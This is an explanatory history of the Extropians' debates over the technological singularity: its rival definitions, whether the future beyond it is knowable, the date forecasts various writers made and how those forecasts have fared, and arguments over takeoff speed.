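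Benford, a physicist and novelist, expected something similar. He thought that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity, and that "a simple resistive term", representing drag from things like glitches, power failures and angry neighbours, could make any singularity non-singular. Under hyperbolic growth, dN/dt = cN², the quantity N becomes infinite. If drag subtracts bN³ from that growth rate, N levels off at c/b instead.

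The definitions disagree about whether this world has had a singularity.

| Definition | Has there been a singularity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Yes, in 2040 | The machine exists |
| Bostrom's verticality | No | The technology people use changes at an ordinary pace |
| Bostrom's unpredictability | No | People can still predict most of the physical world |
| Vinge's two points | Yes | The machine exists, and people understand its work less well than past advances |
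| Sandberg's transcension | No | People are still human |
| Sandberg's prediction horizon | Partly | People can foresee the street but not the machine's ideas |
| The FAQ's fastest progress | Nobody can tell yet | Progress may be faster later |
| Chislenko's concept horizon | For some people | Each person loses track at a different time |
| Broderick's Spike | No | Everyday technology is still easy to anticipate |
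| Yudkowsky's runaway feedback | Only if the machine improves itself | The loop can run in software while factories stay the same |

Two Extropians in 2060 could therefore agree on every fact about their world and still disagree about whether the singularity had happened. Bostrom considered a similar case, superintelligence without nanotechnology, and thought it might well count as a singularity because important features of the world could still change very quickly, especially if those features include thoughts and experiences. He did not think nanotechnology without superintelligence would count, because people would still have to design everything themselves, and Vinge agreed.

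### Whether anyone could know what lay beyond

People at the symposium mostly objected to Vinge's claim that what came after the singularity would be unknowable. He had compared people trying to understand posthumans with goldfish trying to understand people. When he discussed the singularity elsewhere, people usually doubted that machines could ever match human minds.

Hanson thought the goldfish comparison put all minds on a single scale, on which each can understand only those near or below it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly. People can, so with enough knowledge about minds they could understand the general nature of a much more capable one. No individual understands everything a large organisation does, but groups of people manage it between them. He expected the future to become gradually harder to foresee with distance, as usual,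 rather than impossible to foresee beyond some point.

Another subscriber, Damien Sullivan, pointed out that an old computer and a new one differ greatly in speed and memory, but either can in principle run the other's programs, whereas a wristwatch cannot. He thought people were already like the computers in this respect. But speed would still matter, because a person who needed ten thousand years to follow a superintelligence's plan would understand it too late to do anything about it.

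Finney took the comparison with animals more seriously. In a message that he posted in July and again in September, he asked what insects need to know about people. A butterfly does not understand a collector's motives, but it flies away from large animals, and that is usually enough. Fleas and cockroaches thrive around people. People might likewise predict some of what posthumans do without understanding their thoughts. But insects have evolved among larger animals for a very long time, and people would meet posthumans with no such preparation. Even insects that have lived successfully among people for years cannot foresee some human actions, such as calling an exterminator.

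Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he expected them to follow some of the rules of economics. Under his "track hypothesis", a superintelligence would have the values its makers gave it and enough power to shape the world to fit them, so anyone who knew the makers' values would know roughly where history was going. Bostrom allowed that this could fail if the makers made a serious mistake. That is a large exception, because people who don't know whether a mistake has happened can't rely on the makers' values to predict the course of history.

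His practical objection was stronger. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can foresee how present choices will affect it, so nobody has any reason to try to make it go well. Vinge had wanted people to choose the starting conditions carefully, which makes sense only if they can foresee some of the results.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, asked what it means to call an event predictable. The winner of the 1996 American presidential election was not certain beforehand, but Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. People can make useful predictions about a world with superintelligence if they can find some outcomes more likely than others. They can also rule some out. Relativity gives good reason to think that no mind will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used facts known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown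 quantum state, so people can discover new limits on future technology without new physics. But Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about politics, society or the economy, which matter more to most people.

Hanson and Sandberg also thought the claim was harmful. Sandberg complained that it ended discussions the way "It is the Will of God" does. Hanson said many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

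Vinge had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but for the past five or ten years he had found a more moderate view increasingly plausible. On this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, and the unconscious part vastly more complex. Such a mind would seem to people rather like a human with extraordinarily good intuition. For the argument, Vinge fell back on what he called the "mild form", that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to know about. He also said that if the change came slowly, speculating about superhumans would be a matter of life and death. This was close to the rebuke Hanson had asked for.

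Hanson was mostly satisfied. He found it hard to object to "qualitatively less understandable", and said the central issue was now timing. Vinge kept to the weaker wording in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), where he described what lies beyond the singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". Hanson and the others had shown that "unknowable" was too strong, but most of what they could predict was so general that people could learn almost nothing from it about whether their grandchildren would be all right.

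### Later attempts to sort the meanings

The word's meaning kept changing. In a letter to the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, Yudkowsky complained that it was back to where it began. The word had first referred to mathematical functions that go to infinity, then to the centres of black holes, and then to the breakdown in understanding that Vinge described. Now people were applying it to any graph of the future that went to infinity, including graphs of world population, which had nothing to do with intelligence.

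More changed his use of the word without changing his forecast. At the symposium he had written that he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning rapid change with no sudden break. Four years later, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), he and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, discussed three definitions of a singularity: a prediction horizon, a runaway advance of machines that leaves people behind, and a surge into a posthuman era. More told Kurzweil that he expected the surge kind.

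The best-known classification is Yudkowsky's *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), published on the blog of his employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
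| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly |

Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Someone who extends today's rate of computer improvement to 2099 is predicting what happens in a world full of superhuman minds, which is impossible under the strong event horizon claim. The same forecast also conflicts with an intelligence explosion, in which faster minds would push progress beyond today's rate. He was annoyed by people who mashed the three ideas together into "Singularity paste".

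His classification works better for arguments than for people. He had once mixed the definitions himself. At the symposium he defined the singularity as runaway feedback, but when he came to the question of what life would be like afterwards, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. His list also names Vinge as the only advocate of the event horizon, although by then Vinge was publicly defending little more than its core claim.

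Yudkowsky refused to count the old FAQ's definition as a school of thought. He argued that it identified a moment but gave no reason to care about it and drew no conclusions from it. This is a little harsh, because the FAQ did argue that progress must eventually slow down, which, if true, is a reason to doubt forecasts of endless acceleration.

Sandberg later counted nine meanings, including a crisis brought on by growing complexity, a shift to new forms of organisation, and literally infinite progress, which he thought few people, if any, found plausible. He kept three main groups and credited them to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose lists of three differ. Bostrom listed the arrival of superintelligence without saying how it would come about, while Yudkowsky required a feedback loop. The distinction matters because machines could overtake people without any acceleration or explosion. In one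 of Sandberg's own models, this eventually happens when human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line, a + bt.

The philosophical paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a stricter definition. It defines a singularity hypothesis as the claim that the growth of a specified quantity will accelerate and that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Sandberg's straight-line case doesn't meet that definition, even though machines end up outthinking everyone in it, which easily meets Bostrom's test for superintelligence.

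### Which meanings have a date

A prediction horizon moves as people approach it. Eder and McCluskey had noticed this in the FAQ, and More divided his prediction horizon into one version with a fixed date and another without. Ruth, the subscriber who in 1996 expected forecasting to become pointless in 2030, could see 34 years ahead. If faster change halves that distance every twenty years, she can see 17 years ahead in 2016, to 2033, and eight and a half years ahead in 2036, to 2044. The horizon keeps getting closer, but she never reaches it. If her foresight instead shrinks by six months every year, it runs out in 2064. The singularity does not arrive in 2030 in either case, although her forecast was reasonable when she made it.

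During the open debate, a subscriber named Michael Lorrey argued that the singularity would always be in the future, because people would grow more capable as they approached it and would go on thinking of themselves as human. Vinge agreed that someone who became greater than human might well see it as a horizon. He still preferred "singularity", because "horizon" suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. He pointed out that although an embryo becomes a child, it would be odd to say that the embryo had merely moved its horizon.

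The creation of the first superhuman mind is an event, so it can have a date. People might argue for years about which machine was first, but a forecast that one will exist by 2030 can turn out to be wrong. The FAQ's moment of fastest progress also has a date, though people could be sure of it only after progress had slowed. The FAQ predicted that the singularity would come in about 2035, but it based that date mainly on when computers would rival human brains, which is a different event.

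## How the dates were worked out, and how they fared

The FAQ's 2035 was one of many years in circulation. Yudkowsky alone named 2005, 2008, 2025 and 2040 between 1997 and 2001, and he could have meant all four sincerely, because he was answering different questions. In October 1997 he told the list that the singularity could happen "any day now", which he meant "more in the sense of potential than probability". He thought 2008 was the most probable year and that the singularity would certainly come by 2025. A few years later he declined to project a date. He instead had a "target date" of 2005, which he thought he might meet with funding of a hundred million dollars a year.

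These statements can be wrong in different ways. "Any day now" means only that something is possible, so no passing year can refute it. A most probable year is a weak forecast, since somebody might give 2008 a ten per cent chance and every other year less. A range fails only when its last year has passed. A deadline depends on work and money, and since nobody gave Yudkowsky his hundred million dollars, the missed 2005 deadline is little evidence about his foresight. The 2010 target in his *Plan to Singularity* was also a deadline.

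The 2040 date is the easiest to misread. In June 1999 Yudkowsky estimated that uploading a single person would take a Manhattan Project and the technology of 2040, but he marked the estimate "CRNS", for "current rate, no singularity". He expected the singularity long before then, so the date assumed a future he didn't expect. In October 1998 a subscriber replying to a request for dates had also described a future they didn't expect, at more length. The subscriber thought the various technological trends would meet in about 2025, or by 2005 with one breakthrough. They then described a 2050 with home neurosurgery kits, but called that scenario "ludicrous" because either the singularity or a catastrophe would have come first.

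### Vinge's thirty years

In the abstract of his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote "within thirty years", which gives 2023. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, lists the forecast as closed and incorrect in its entry *Vernor Vinge*. But in the body of the paper Vinge gave a later end date: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He added this because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge wanted a fixed date because "within thirty years" sounds equally current whenever somebody reads it.

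The website's mistake is understandable, because just before giving the range Vinge says that he expects superhuman intelligence "during the next thirty years", and 2030 is thirty-seven years after 1993. But the range is more exact, and he kept to it. In notes from 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) still called it reasonable. When an interviewer pressed him on it at a conference in 2008, he again said 2030, "barring major human disasters", according to a blogger's report, *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008). Two years later, when friends were asking him whether the singularity was on schedule, Vinge (2010) repeated the range in *The Technological Singularity*. He died in 2024, more than six years before the end of the range.

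Vinge pointed to the steady improvement of computer hardware and cited Moravec, but he did not calculate the range. Most people at the 1992 workshop had accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, which, counted from 1992, gives 2002 to 2032, very close to Vinge's own dates. Vinge expected good software to need many false starts, so intelligent machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

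By 2003 he thought that he had left out the best argument against himself. People might build the hardware and never learn to organise it. He offered a half-serious law to go with this possibility: the greatest possible effectiveness of software rises with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. If hardware H doubles every two years, and S is the effectiveness of software, then

$$H = 2^{t/2}, \qquad S = k\log_2 H = \frac{k}{2}\,t.$$

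Hardware improves exponentially, but software improves by only a fixed amount every two years. At that rate, software might still overtake people eventually, but nobody could predict the date from a hardware curve, as nearly everyone in the 1990s was trying to do.

### Counting doublings

The hardware method has three steps. The forecaster estimates the computing power of a brain, B, and that of an affordable computer, C, and then counts how many doublings separate them. If each doubling takes d years, the date is

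$$T = T_0 + d\,\log_2\frac{B}{C},$$

where T₀ is the year of the calculation.

In the FAQ by Hibbert and colleagues, Eder and McCluskey assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing up to 1,000 times a second, which makes 10¹⁷ bits a second. A 64-bit chip running at 300 megahertz handled about 1.9 × 10¹⁰. They estimated that an employer could buy a hundred complete PCs for the cost of hiring one engineer, and together those PCs would handle about 2 × 10¹². The brain's figure was 50,000 times higher, a gap of roughly 16 doublings. At two years per doubling, computers would close it 32 years after 1998, in 2030. Eder and McCluskey gave 2035 as the "most common guess" without explaining the extra five years, so the calculation looks more like support for a date that people already had than the source of it.

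With 18-month doublings, the same 16 steps take 24 years and end in 2022. The assumption of a hundred PCs affects the date just as much. A single PC had about one five-millionth of the brain's computing power, a gap of 22 doublings, which moves the date to about 2043 at the slower pace and 2031 at the faster one. All these dates assume the same computing power for the brain and the same starting chip.

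Errors in estimating the brain's computing power change the predicted date surprisingly little. If the estimate is ten times too low, computers need 3.3 more doublings to match the brain, which takes less than seven years at two years per doubling. This is why people with very different opinions of the brain could produce similar dates. At the 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers were within three orders of magnitude of the brain, and another thought they might be ten orders short. These estimates differ by a factor of ten million, but at two years per doubling the resulting dates are only about 46 years apart. The formula has no term for software, however.

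In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) did the calculation more carefully, using two estimates of the brain's computing power. The lower, 10¹⁴ operations a second, came from Moravec, who had worked out how much computing it takes to imitate the retina's detection of edges and scaled this up to the whole brain. For the higher estimate, Bostrom multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and five bits per signal. He rounded the result, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷, although his dates fit the unrounded figure better.

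He compared these estimates with the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. (Eder and McCluskey credited a hundred office PCs with slightly more than this, because they counted every bit a chip could handle in each clock cycle.) Matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power would take about six doublings, which meant 2004 if computers doubled in speed every year and about 2008 if they took 18 months. They would match the higher estimate in 2015 or 2024, respectively.

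These forecasts did well. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, passing Moravec's figure within the predicted window. The American supercomputer Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018. Bostrom had been cautious about the later dates because he doubted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, had much predictive value beyond about 2012, so their accuracy was partly luck.

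His predictions about software were less accurate. His "wild guess" was that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's learning rules well enough for programmers to copy them. He doubted that backpropagation, the usual way of training artificial neural networks, would scale beyond small ones, and noted that it was biologically unrealistic. Much as he expected, programmers did get capable machines by giving learning systems enormous computing power, but the large networks of the 2020s learn by backpropagation.

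Bostrom also had to explain why earlier forecasts, such as Good's, had failed. He quoted Moravec's answer that AI researchers had missed most of the growth in computing power. They had $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing became cheaper, but their budgets shrank as quickly, and for decades their programs ran on about as much computing power as an insect's brain. On this account, the old failures are not evidence of what would happen once the hardware improved. This explains the stagnation well, but the explanation came after the fact, and Good had not made his forecast conditional on research budgets.

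Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* makes a forecast about hardware and adds an argument about superintelligence, though people often cite it as a prediction of superintelligence by 2033. Its abstract promises to outline "the case for believing" that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the century. The same wording is in Bostrom (1997), a version dated 10 December, so he did not add it later to weaken the claim. In 2008 he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he put the probability at less than 50 per cent. The next year he told Edge, an online magazine, that the wait might be a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that probably nobody was in a position to know which. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a later version of the argument, he expected supercomputers to reach the higher brain estimate before 2019 even if doublings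 took two years, and again said that software was much harder to date.

Moravec made a bolder forecast in *The Age of Robots*, written in 1993. He expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful within the decade, enough for robots with the senses and movements of a reptile. Robots that learned like mammals would follow, then ones that modelled the world like primates. They would reason like people within half a century, or by about 2043. He assumed that abilities would come in the order in which evolution had produced them. That order hasn't held so far, since computers could write a decent essay before robots could reliably tidy a kitchen.

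### Forecasting the forecasts

Yudkowsky reached 2008 by what he called his "oddest calculating method yet", which ignored computers altogether and extrapolated the forecasts. By his reckoning, people in 1980 had expected the singularity in 2035, and people in 1995 expected it in 2020. The expected date had therefore moved fifteen years closer in fifteen years, on top of the fifteen years that had simply gone by. If t is the current year and E the year people expect, then

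$$E = 2035 - (t - 1980) = 4015 - t.$$

The singularity arrives when the expected year equals the current year, so 2t = 4015 and t = 2007.5, which he gave as 2008. He found the argument "strangely compelling, perhaps because it sounds so meta".

The extrapolation is a joke, or nearly one, but it shows how little a straight line through two points can prove. Extended back to 1965, the line gives an expected date of 2050 for the singularity, but Good, the best-known forecaster of that year, expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2001. Extended forward to 2010, it gives an expected date of 2005, which had already passed.

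Finney saw the opposite trend. In January 1999 he observed that fusion power, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s, so the expected year was always t + 20 and never got any closer. He thought nanotechnology would probably follow the same pattern, although players of an online forecasting game then expected it in the early 2020s. He was more hopeful about biotechnology. The two men disagreed about how expectations had moved because they remembered different ones.

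Yudkowsky also argued for 2025 by calling it "well into the 22nd century, in inflation-adjusted 1974 years", meaning that the 51 years between 1974 and 2025 would contain at least 126 years' worth of progress at the 1974 pace. Progress would have to average about two and a half times its 1974 speed, which is possible, but the argument doesn't establish whether 126 years of 1974-style progress would be enough to build a superintelligence. He also offered two-to-one odds that either the singularity or the end of the world would follow within two years once "Big Money" began pouring into the field. Companies have now spent enormous sums on AI for more than two years, and neither has happened.

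### Clemmensen's 2006

Dan Clemmensen, who designed data communications equipment, gave the earliest date that anyone on the list seriously defended. His paper *Paths to the Singularity* (1996) explains his reasoning but doesn't give a year. He thought AI research had major gaps to fill, so he looked for a route that needed no scientific breakthrough. He proposed that a person and a computer could work together so closely that they were, in effect, one superhuman engineer. The person would set goals, spot patterns and make decisions, while the computer would search, calculate and show its results as moving images, rather like a flight simulator. A screen, a joystick and a microphone would probably be enough hardware. He thought only the software was missing, and that once it existed, the person and computer could use their combined abilities to improve it.

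Clemmensen expected so little delay because he thought the hardware was already on his desk, while people who counted doublings had to wait for it. But he called the software "the hard part" and did not estimate how long it would take to write. Programmers have had much better screens and computers in the thirty years since, but no partnership of this kind has led to runaway self-improvement.

Clemmensen (2001) rejoined the list after some years with *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, in which he restated his prediction that the singularity would come no later than 2006. He added that he had also told Broderick to disregard any prediction made more than a year ahead. His cable company had just reached his street, four years later than first promised, and he suggested that cable and telephone companies were the only force on the planet that could delay the singularity.

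The following January, Rafal Smigrodzki, another subscriber, thought Yudkowsky had predicted the singularity for 2006. Yudkowsky replied that Clemmensen was the only person he knew of who had. Smigrodzki then searched the archive and found that a year earlier Yudkowsky had put the singularity between 2008 and 2025 (Smigrodzki 2002, *When Singularity?*).

Clemmensen defended his date. He admitted it was "arbitrary", since in 1996 he had simply said "within ten years", but he claimed that everyone who had changed their forecast had moved to an earlier date, so opinion was shifting toward his. Yudkowsky appears to be a counterexample. Smigrodzki's search had just shown that Yudkowsky gave 2008 as the most probable year in 1997, but by 2001 gave it as the earliest year in his range.

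Clemmensen also argued that nobody should expect to see the singularity coming. If progress is exponential, most of the change happens at the end. If it works more like water freezing, a single breakthrough by a small group could trigger the singularity without warning. He may have been right, but the absence of any sign of a singularity in 2002 was as consistent with 2060 as with 2006, so it gave no reason to prefer 2006. He concluded, "2006 is a guess, but it is not completely ridiculous."

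### Assemblers by 2026

In 1995 *Extropy* asked seven people, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, to estimate when various technologies would arrive, among them indefinite lifespans and self-replicating machines that would consume asteroids. Drexler's answers implied that by 2026 people would have working assemblers, uploaded minds and the ability to revive cryonics patients. None of these exists, and a later scoring ranked him last of the seven.

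Drexler's record is better than this suggests. In *Engines of Creation* he predicted a worldwide hypertext system within about ten years, which few people imagined in 1986, and the World Wide Web appeared within that period. But hypertext needed only software and networks that engineers already knew how to build, while assemblers required somebody to invent every intermediate machine and find a customer for it, as Krieger had warned in the FAQ.

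Some subscribers were suspicious of the exercise. In December 1996 one posted *PREDICTION*, a message subtitled "Naive extrapolation", about an old article in which the science writer G. Harry Stine had extrapolated technological trends. One illustration showed a couple in a lunar colony dining above a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf course. Stine gave no year for the colony, and the subscriber commented, "Good move." He recommended the article especially to people who liked to attach dates to their predictions.

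### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil published the best-known dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. He also expected brain scans to give programmers a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He predicted that by 2029 they would use the computing power and the model to build a machine that could pass Turing's test, holding a conversation as convincingly as a person.

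Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045. By then, he calculated, $1,000 would buy about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and a single year's production of computers would be about a billion times as powerful as all the human brains of 2005. Going from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in 25 years takes 33 doublings, one every nine months. If each doubling took 18 months, the increase would take until 2070, and at the FAQ's two years it would take until 2086. Kurzweil expected the doublings to speed up because a successful industry attracts more money, which pays for faster progress.

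Kurzweil's date of 2045 is a fairly arbitrary benchmark for total computing power. In his scheme, the first machine more intelligent than a person would exist well before then. The fifteen-year gap between 2045 and Vinge's 2030 overstates their disagreement, because Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is much closer to the event that Vinge had in mind.

The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil had confused collecting data about the brain with understanding it. The data might grow exponentially while understanding grew linearly, a point close to Vinge's half-serious law about software. This objection weakened the case for Kurzweil's route to machine intelligence more than the case for his date, because programmers built fluent conversational machines without a working model of the brain. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges given five minutes took the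 language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor had set much stricter rules, including two-hour interviews.

Kurzweil has claimed that 86 per cent of his earlier predictions were right. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored him at 7 per cent and complained of his optimistic "rounding up" of facts. The gap is so wide that the scores must depend a good deal on who interprets the predictions.

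### The outcomes so far

Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. By December 2026, AI systems outperformed the best people at some kinds of intellectual work but had not met that standard. The table uses that standard for forecasts of the singularity and the original wording for other forecasts.

| Forecaster | What was to happen | Kind of date | Position in December 2026 |
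|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine by the end of 2000 | Forecast, "more probable than not" | Missed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Forecast | Missed in 2023 |
| Vinge, 1993 | The same, between 2005 and 2030 | Range | Open |
| Moravec, 1993 | Robots that reason like people by about 2043 | Forecast | Open |
| Drexler, 1995 | Assemblers, uploads and revived cryonics patients by 2026 | Forecast | Missed |
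| Clemmensen, 1996 | Singularity by 2006 | Latest date, by his own account a guess | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1997 | Singularity in 2008 | Most probable year | Missed |
| Yudkowsky, 1997 | Singularity by 2025 | Latest date | Missed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer at 10¹⁴ operations a second, 2004 to 2008 | Range | Correct (2005) |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputer at about 10¹⁷, 2015 to 2024 | Range | Correct (2018) |
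| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence by 2033 | Possibility, under 50 per cent | Open |
| Hibbert and colleagues, 1998 | Singularity in about 2035 | Common guess | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Forecast | Open under strict rules |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Forecast | Open |

Predictions of computer speed were right, but predictions of the singularity have so far been either wrong or too early to judge. All the failed predictions named dates that were too early. This doesn't prove a bias towards optimism, because no other kind of failure can be seen until the singularity happens. A prediction of 2085 may be off by fifty years, but nobody can know that yet. Most of the predictions that are still open named later years, so the fact that they haven't failed is not evidence that they are more accurate.

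### Did people choose dates within their own lifetimes?

Extropians had reason to hope for an early date, because it might save their lives. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the technology just in time for their own old age. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the Maes-Garreau claim, predictions of the singularity cluster just before the year the person making them can expect to die.

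Kelly published a list of forecasters and dates in support, but it was a poor one. It gave Bostrom's date as 2004, but his paper gives that as the earliest year a supercomputer might match the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power. It included only the early end of Yudkowsky's range. It listed Minsky under 2070, although he had also said the wait could be anywhere from five to 500 years.

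If the claim is right and people aim for the end of their own lives, a forecaster of 25 should expect to wait about 55 years and a forecaster of 60 only about 20. Good and Vinge fit fairly well. Both were 48 when they made their forecasts, and they would have been 84 and 86 at the latest dates they gave. Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045, an age most people don't reach, but he expects medicine to keep him alive. Yudkowsky doesn't fit. He was 18 when he chose 2008 and could have expected to live another half-century after it. He was the youngest of the four and should have forecast the longest wait, but he forecast the shortest. Four people are too few to prove or disprove the claim.

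Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim in 2012 on a much larger collection, which included 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They compared the dates with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such clustering. However, more than a third of the predictions were for dates 15 to 25 years ahead. This pattern fits Finney's complaint that AI is always twenty years away far better than it fits Maes's observation.

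Survey results are similar. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016, seniority, which usually rises with age, did not predict how soon a researcher expected human-level machines. AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey* describes a 2005 poll by the sociologist William Bainbridge of 26 technology experts, whose median date for a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085. Anyone over forty who gave that date would have to live past 120 to see it. Bainbridge asked these experts for a date, whereas most of the forecasters in this history volunteered one. People who think superintelligence is a century away seldom publish a date, so published forecasts will look more optimistic than opinion as a whole.

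None of this rules out a weaker form of the charge. Almost anyone under sixty can expect to live another twenty years, so a forecaster who always predicts the singularity in twenty years nearly always expects to see it. Hope might shorten the estimates of young and old forecasters by the same amount, and comparing their estimates by age would not reveal it.

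## The dispute over how fast the change would come

People who agree on when the change will begin can still disagree about how fast it will happen, which forecasters call takeoff speed. Kurzweil allowed sixteen years between a machine passing the Turing test and the singularity. Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list in September 1998 that once people had built a machine with better-than-human scientific ability, the singularity would come "somewhere between one hour and one year later". A person can expect an early start and a slow takeoff, as Kurzweil did, or a late start and a sudden takeoff.

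### Four years to infinity

Yudkowsky gave the case for a fast takeoff in its simplest form in *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay of 1996. Human engineers double the speed of computers about every two years. Suppose that computers as able as those engineers take over the job. As in Solomonoff's model, each doubling then takes half as long as the last, but the first takes two years instead of four. The times add up to

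$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

when the formula gives infinite speed.

Some subscribers doubted even the premise that computer power doubles every two years. In November 1996 Eugene Leitl replied "Not true" to that claim. He thought ordinary chips were already reaching their limits, since memory was hardly getting faster, and he expected the next jump when massively parallel machines became common. Computers kept improving, but since the mid-2000s most of the gains have come from running many processors side by side, much as he expected.

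Hanson told the list in 1998 that the essay was the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but he could not tell whose thinking was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If it was everyone's, computers should have improved much faster as the world's population tripled after 1930. If it was only the hardware designers', hiring twice as many of them should halve the doubling time, and he doubted anyone expected that. Damien Sullivan added that engineers had already been using each generation of chips to design the next for years, and he saw no reason why this loop should become explosive rather than stay exponential.

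Yudkowsky kept to the conclusion even after giving up the calculation. He said he had meant the series only as an introduction to positive feedback, and that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still called the series pessimistic because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computers and any improvement in the quality of thought.

### Harder problems for smarter designers

Hanson's comment for the 1998 symposium raised the more general objection that people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly the longer they practise. IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Engineers with computers on their desks were in effect far smarter than their predecessors, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because "their design tasks got harder".

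A simple equation shows how much depends on the rate at which the tasks get harder. It is only an illustration, and neither man used it:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = a\,I^{\,2-d}.$$

Here I is the intelligence of the machines doing the research, a sets the pace, and d is the rate at which difficulty rises. If nothing gets harder, d is 0 and growth depends on I twice over: smarter machines do more research in a year, and each discovery improves them by a percentage of what they already have. Rising difficulty cancels part of this. Each doubling takes 2^(d−1) times as long as the one before, so if the first takes two years, the rest follow like this:

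| d | Kind of growth | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yudkowsky's series | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.5 | Faster than exponential | 6.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 0.9 | Faster than exponential | 15 years | 30 years |
| 1 | Exponential | 20 years | Never |
| 1.1 | Slower than exponential | 28 years | Never |
| 1.5 | Slower than exponential | 150 years | Never |

Growth becomes infinite in finite time for any d below 1, but whether d is slightly below or slightly above 1 matters less than this suggests. Ten doublings, which make the machines about a thousand times more intelligent, take 15 years if d is 0.9 and 28 years if it is 1.1. Most people would consider that an enormous change over either period.

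Hanson had asked the list whether anyone had figures on the number of people designing computer hardware. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists published some in 2020, finding that keeping Moore's law going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over that period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times, while the research needed for each doubling doubled only about four times. That makes d roughly 0.2, and with that value the series ends after 4.7 years. Hanson was right that the work gets harder, but on these figures it gets harder far too slowly to prevent a runaway, provided that thinking is all the work requires. Chipmakers also need factories, money and tests, and doubling the engineers' speed doesn't double the speed of any of these.

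### More's case for a surge

More's own comment focused on such obstacles. He questioned the assumptions that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically from human-level AI, and that everything would then change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

More was sure that somebody would eventually build human-level AI. But he argued that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not managed to raise it. One very fast machine might do the work of many people, but many people could already divide that work among themselves. The machine would still have limited imagination and have to wait for the results of experiments. He thought a few such machines would make little difference, while millions working together would bring impressively fast improvements without a sudden break. Large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

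The comparison with human scientists is the weaker part of his case, because a machine might be able to read and edit its own program, which scientists cannot do with their brains. It could also copy an improved version of itself as soon as it had one.

More's doubts about the second assumption would apply even if superintelligence arrived overnight. He argued that it would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity had only recently begun to rise, as companies reorganised their work around the machines. He expected a superintelligence to become part of the economy and gradually speed up the whole of it.

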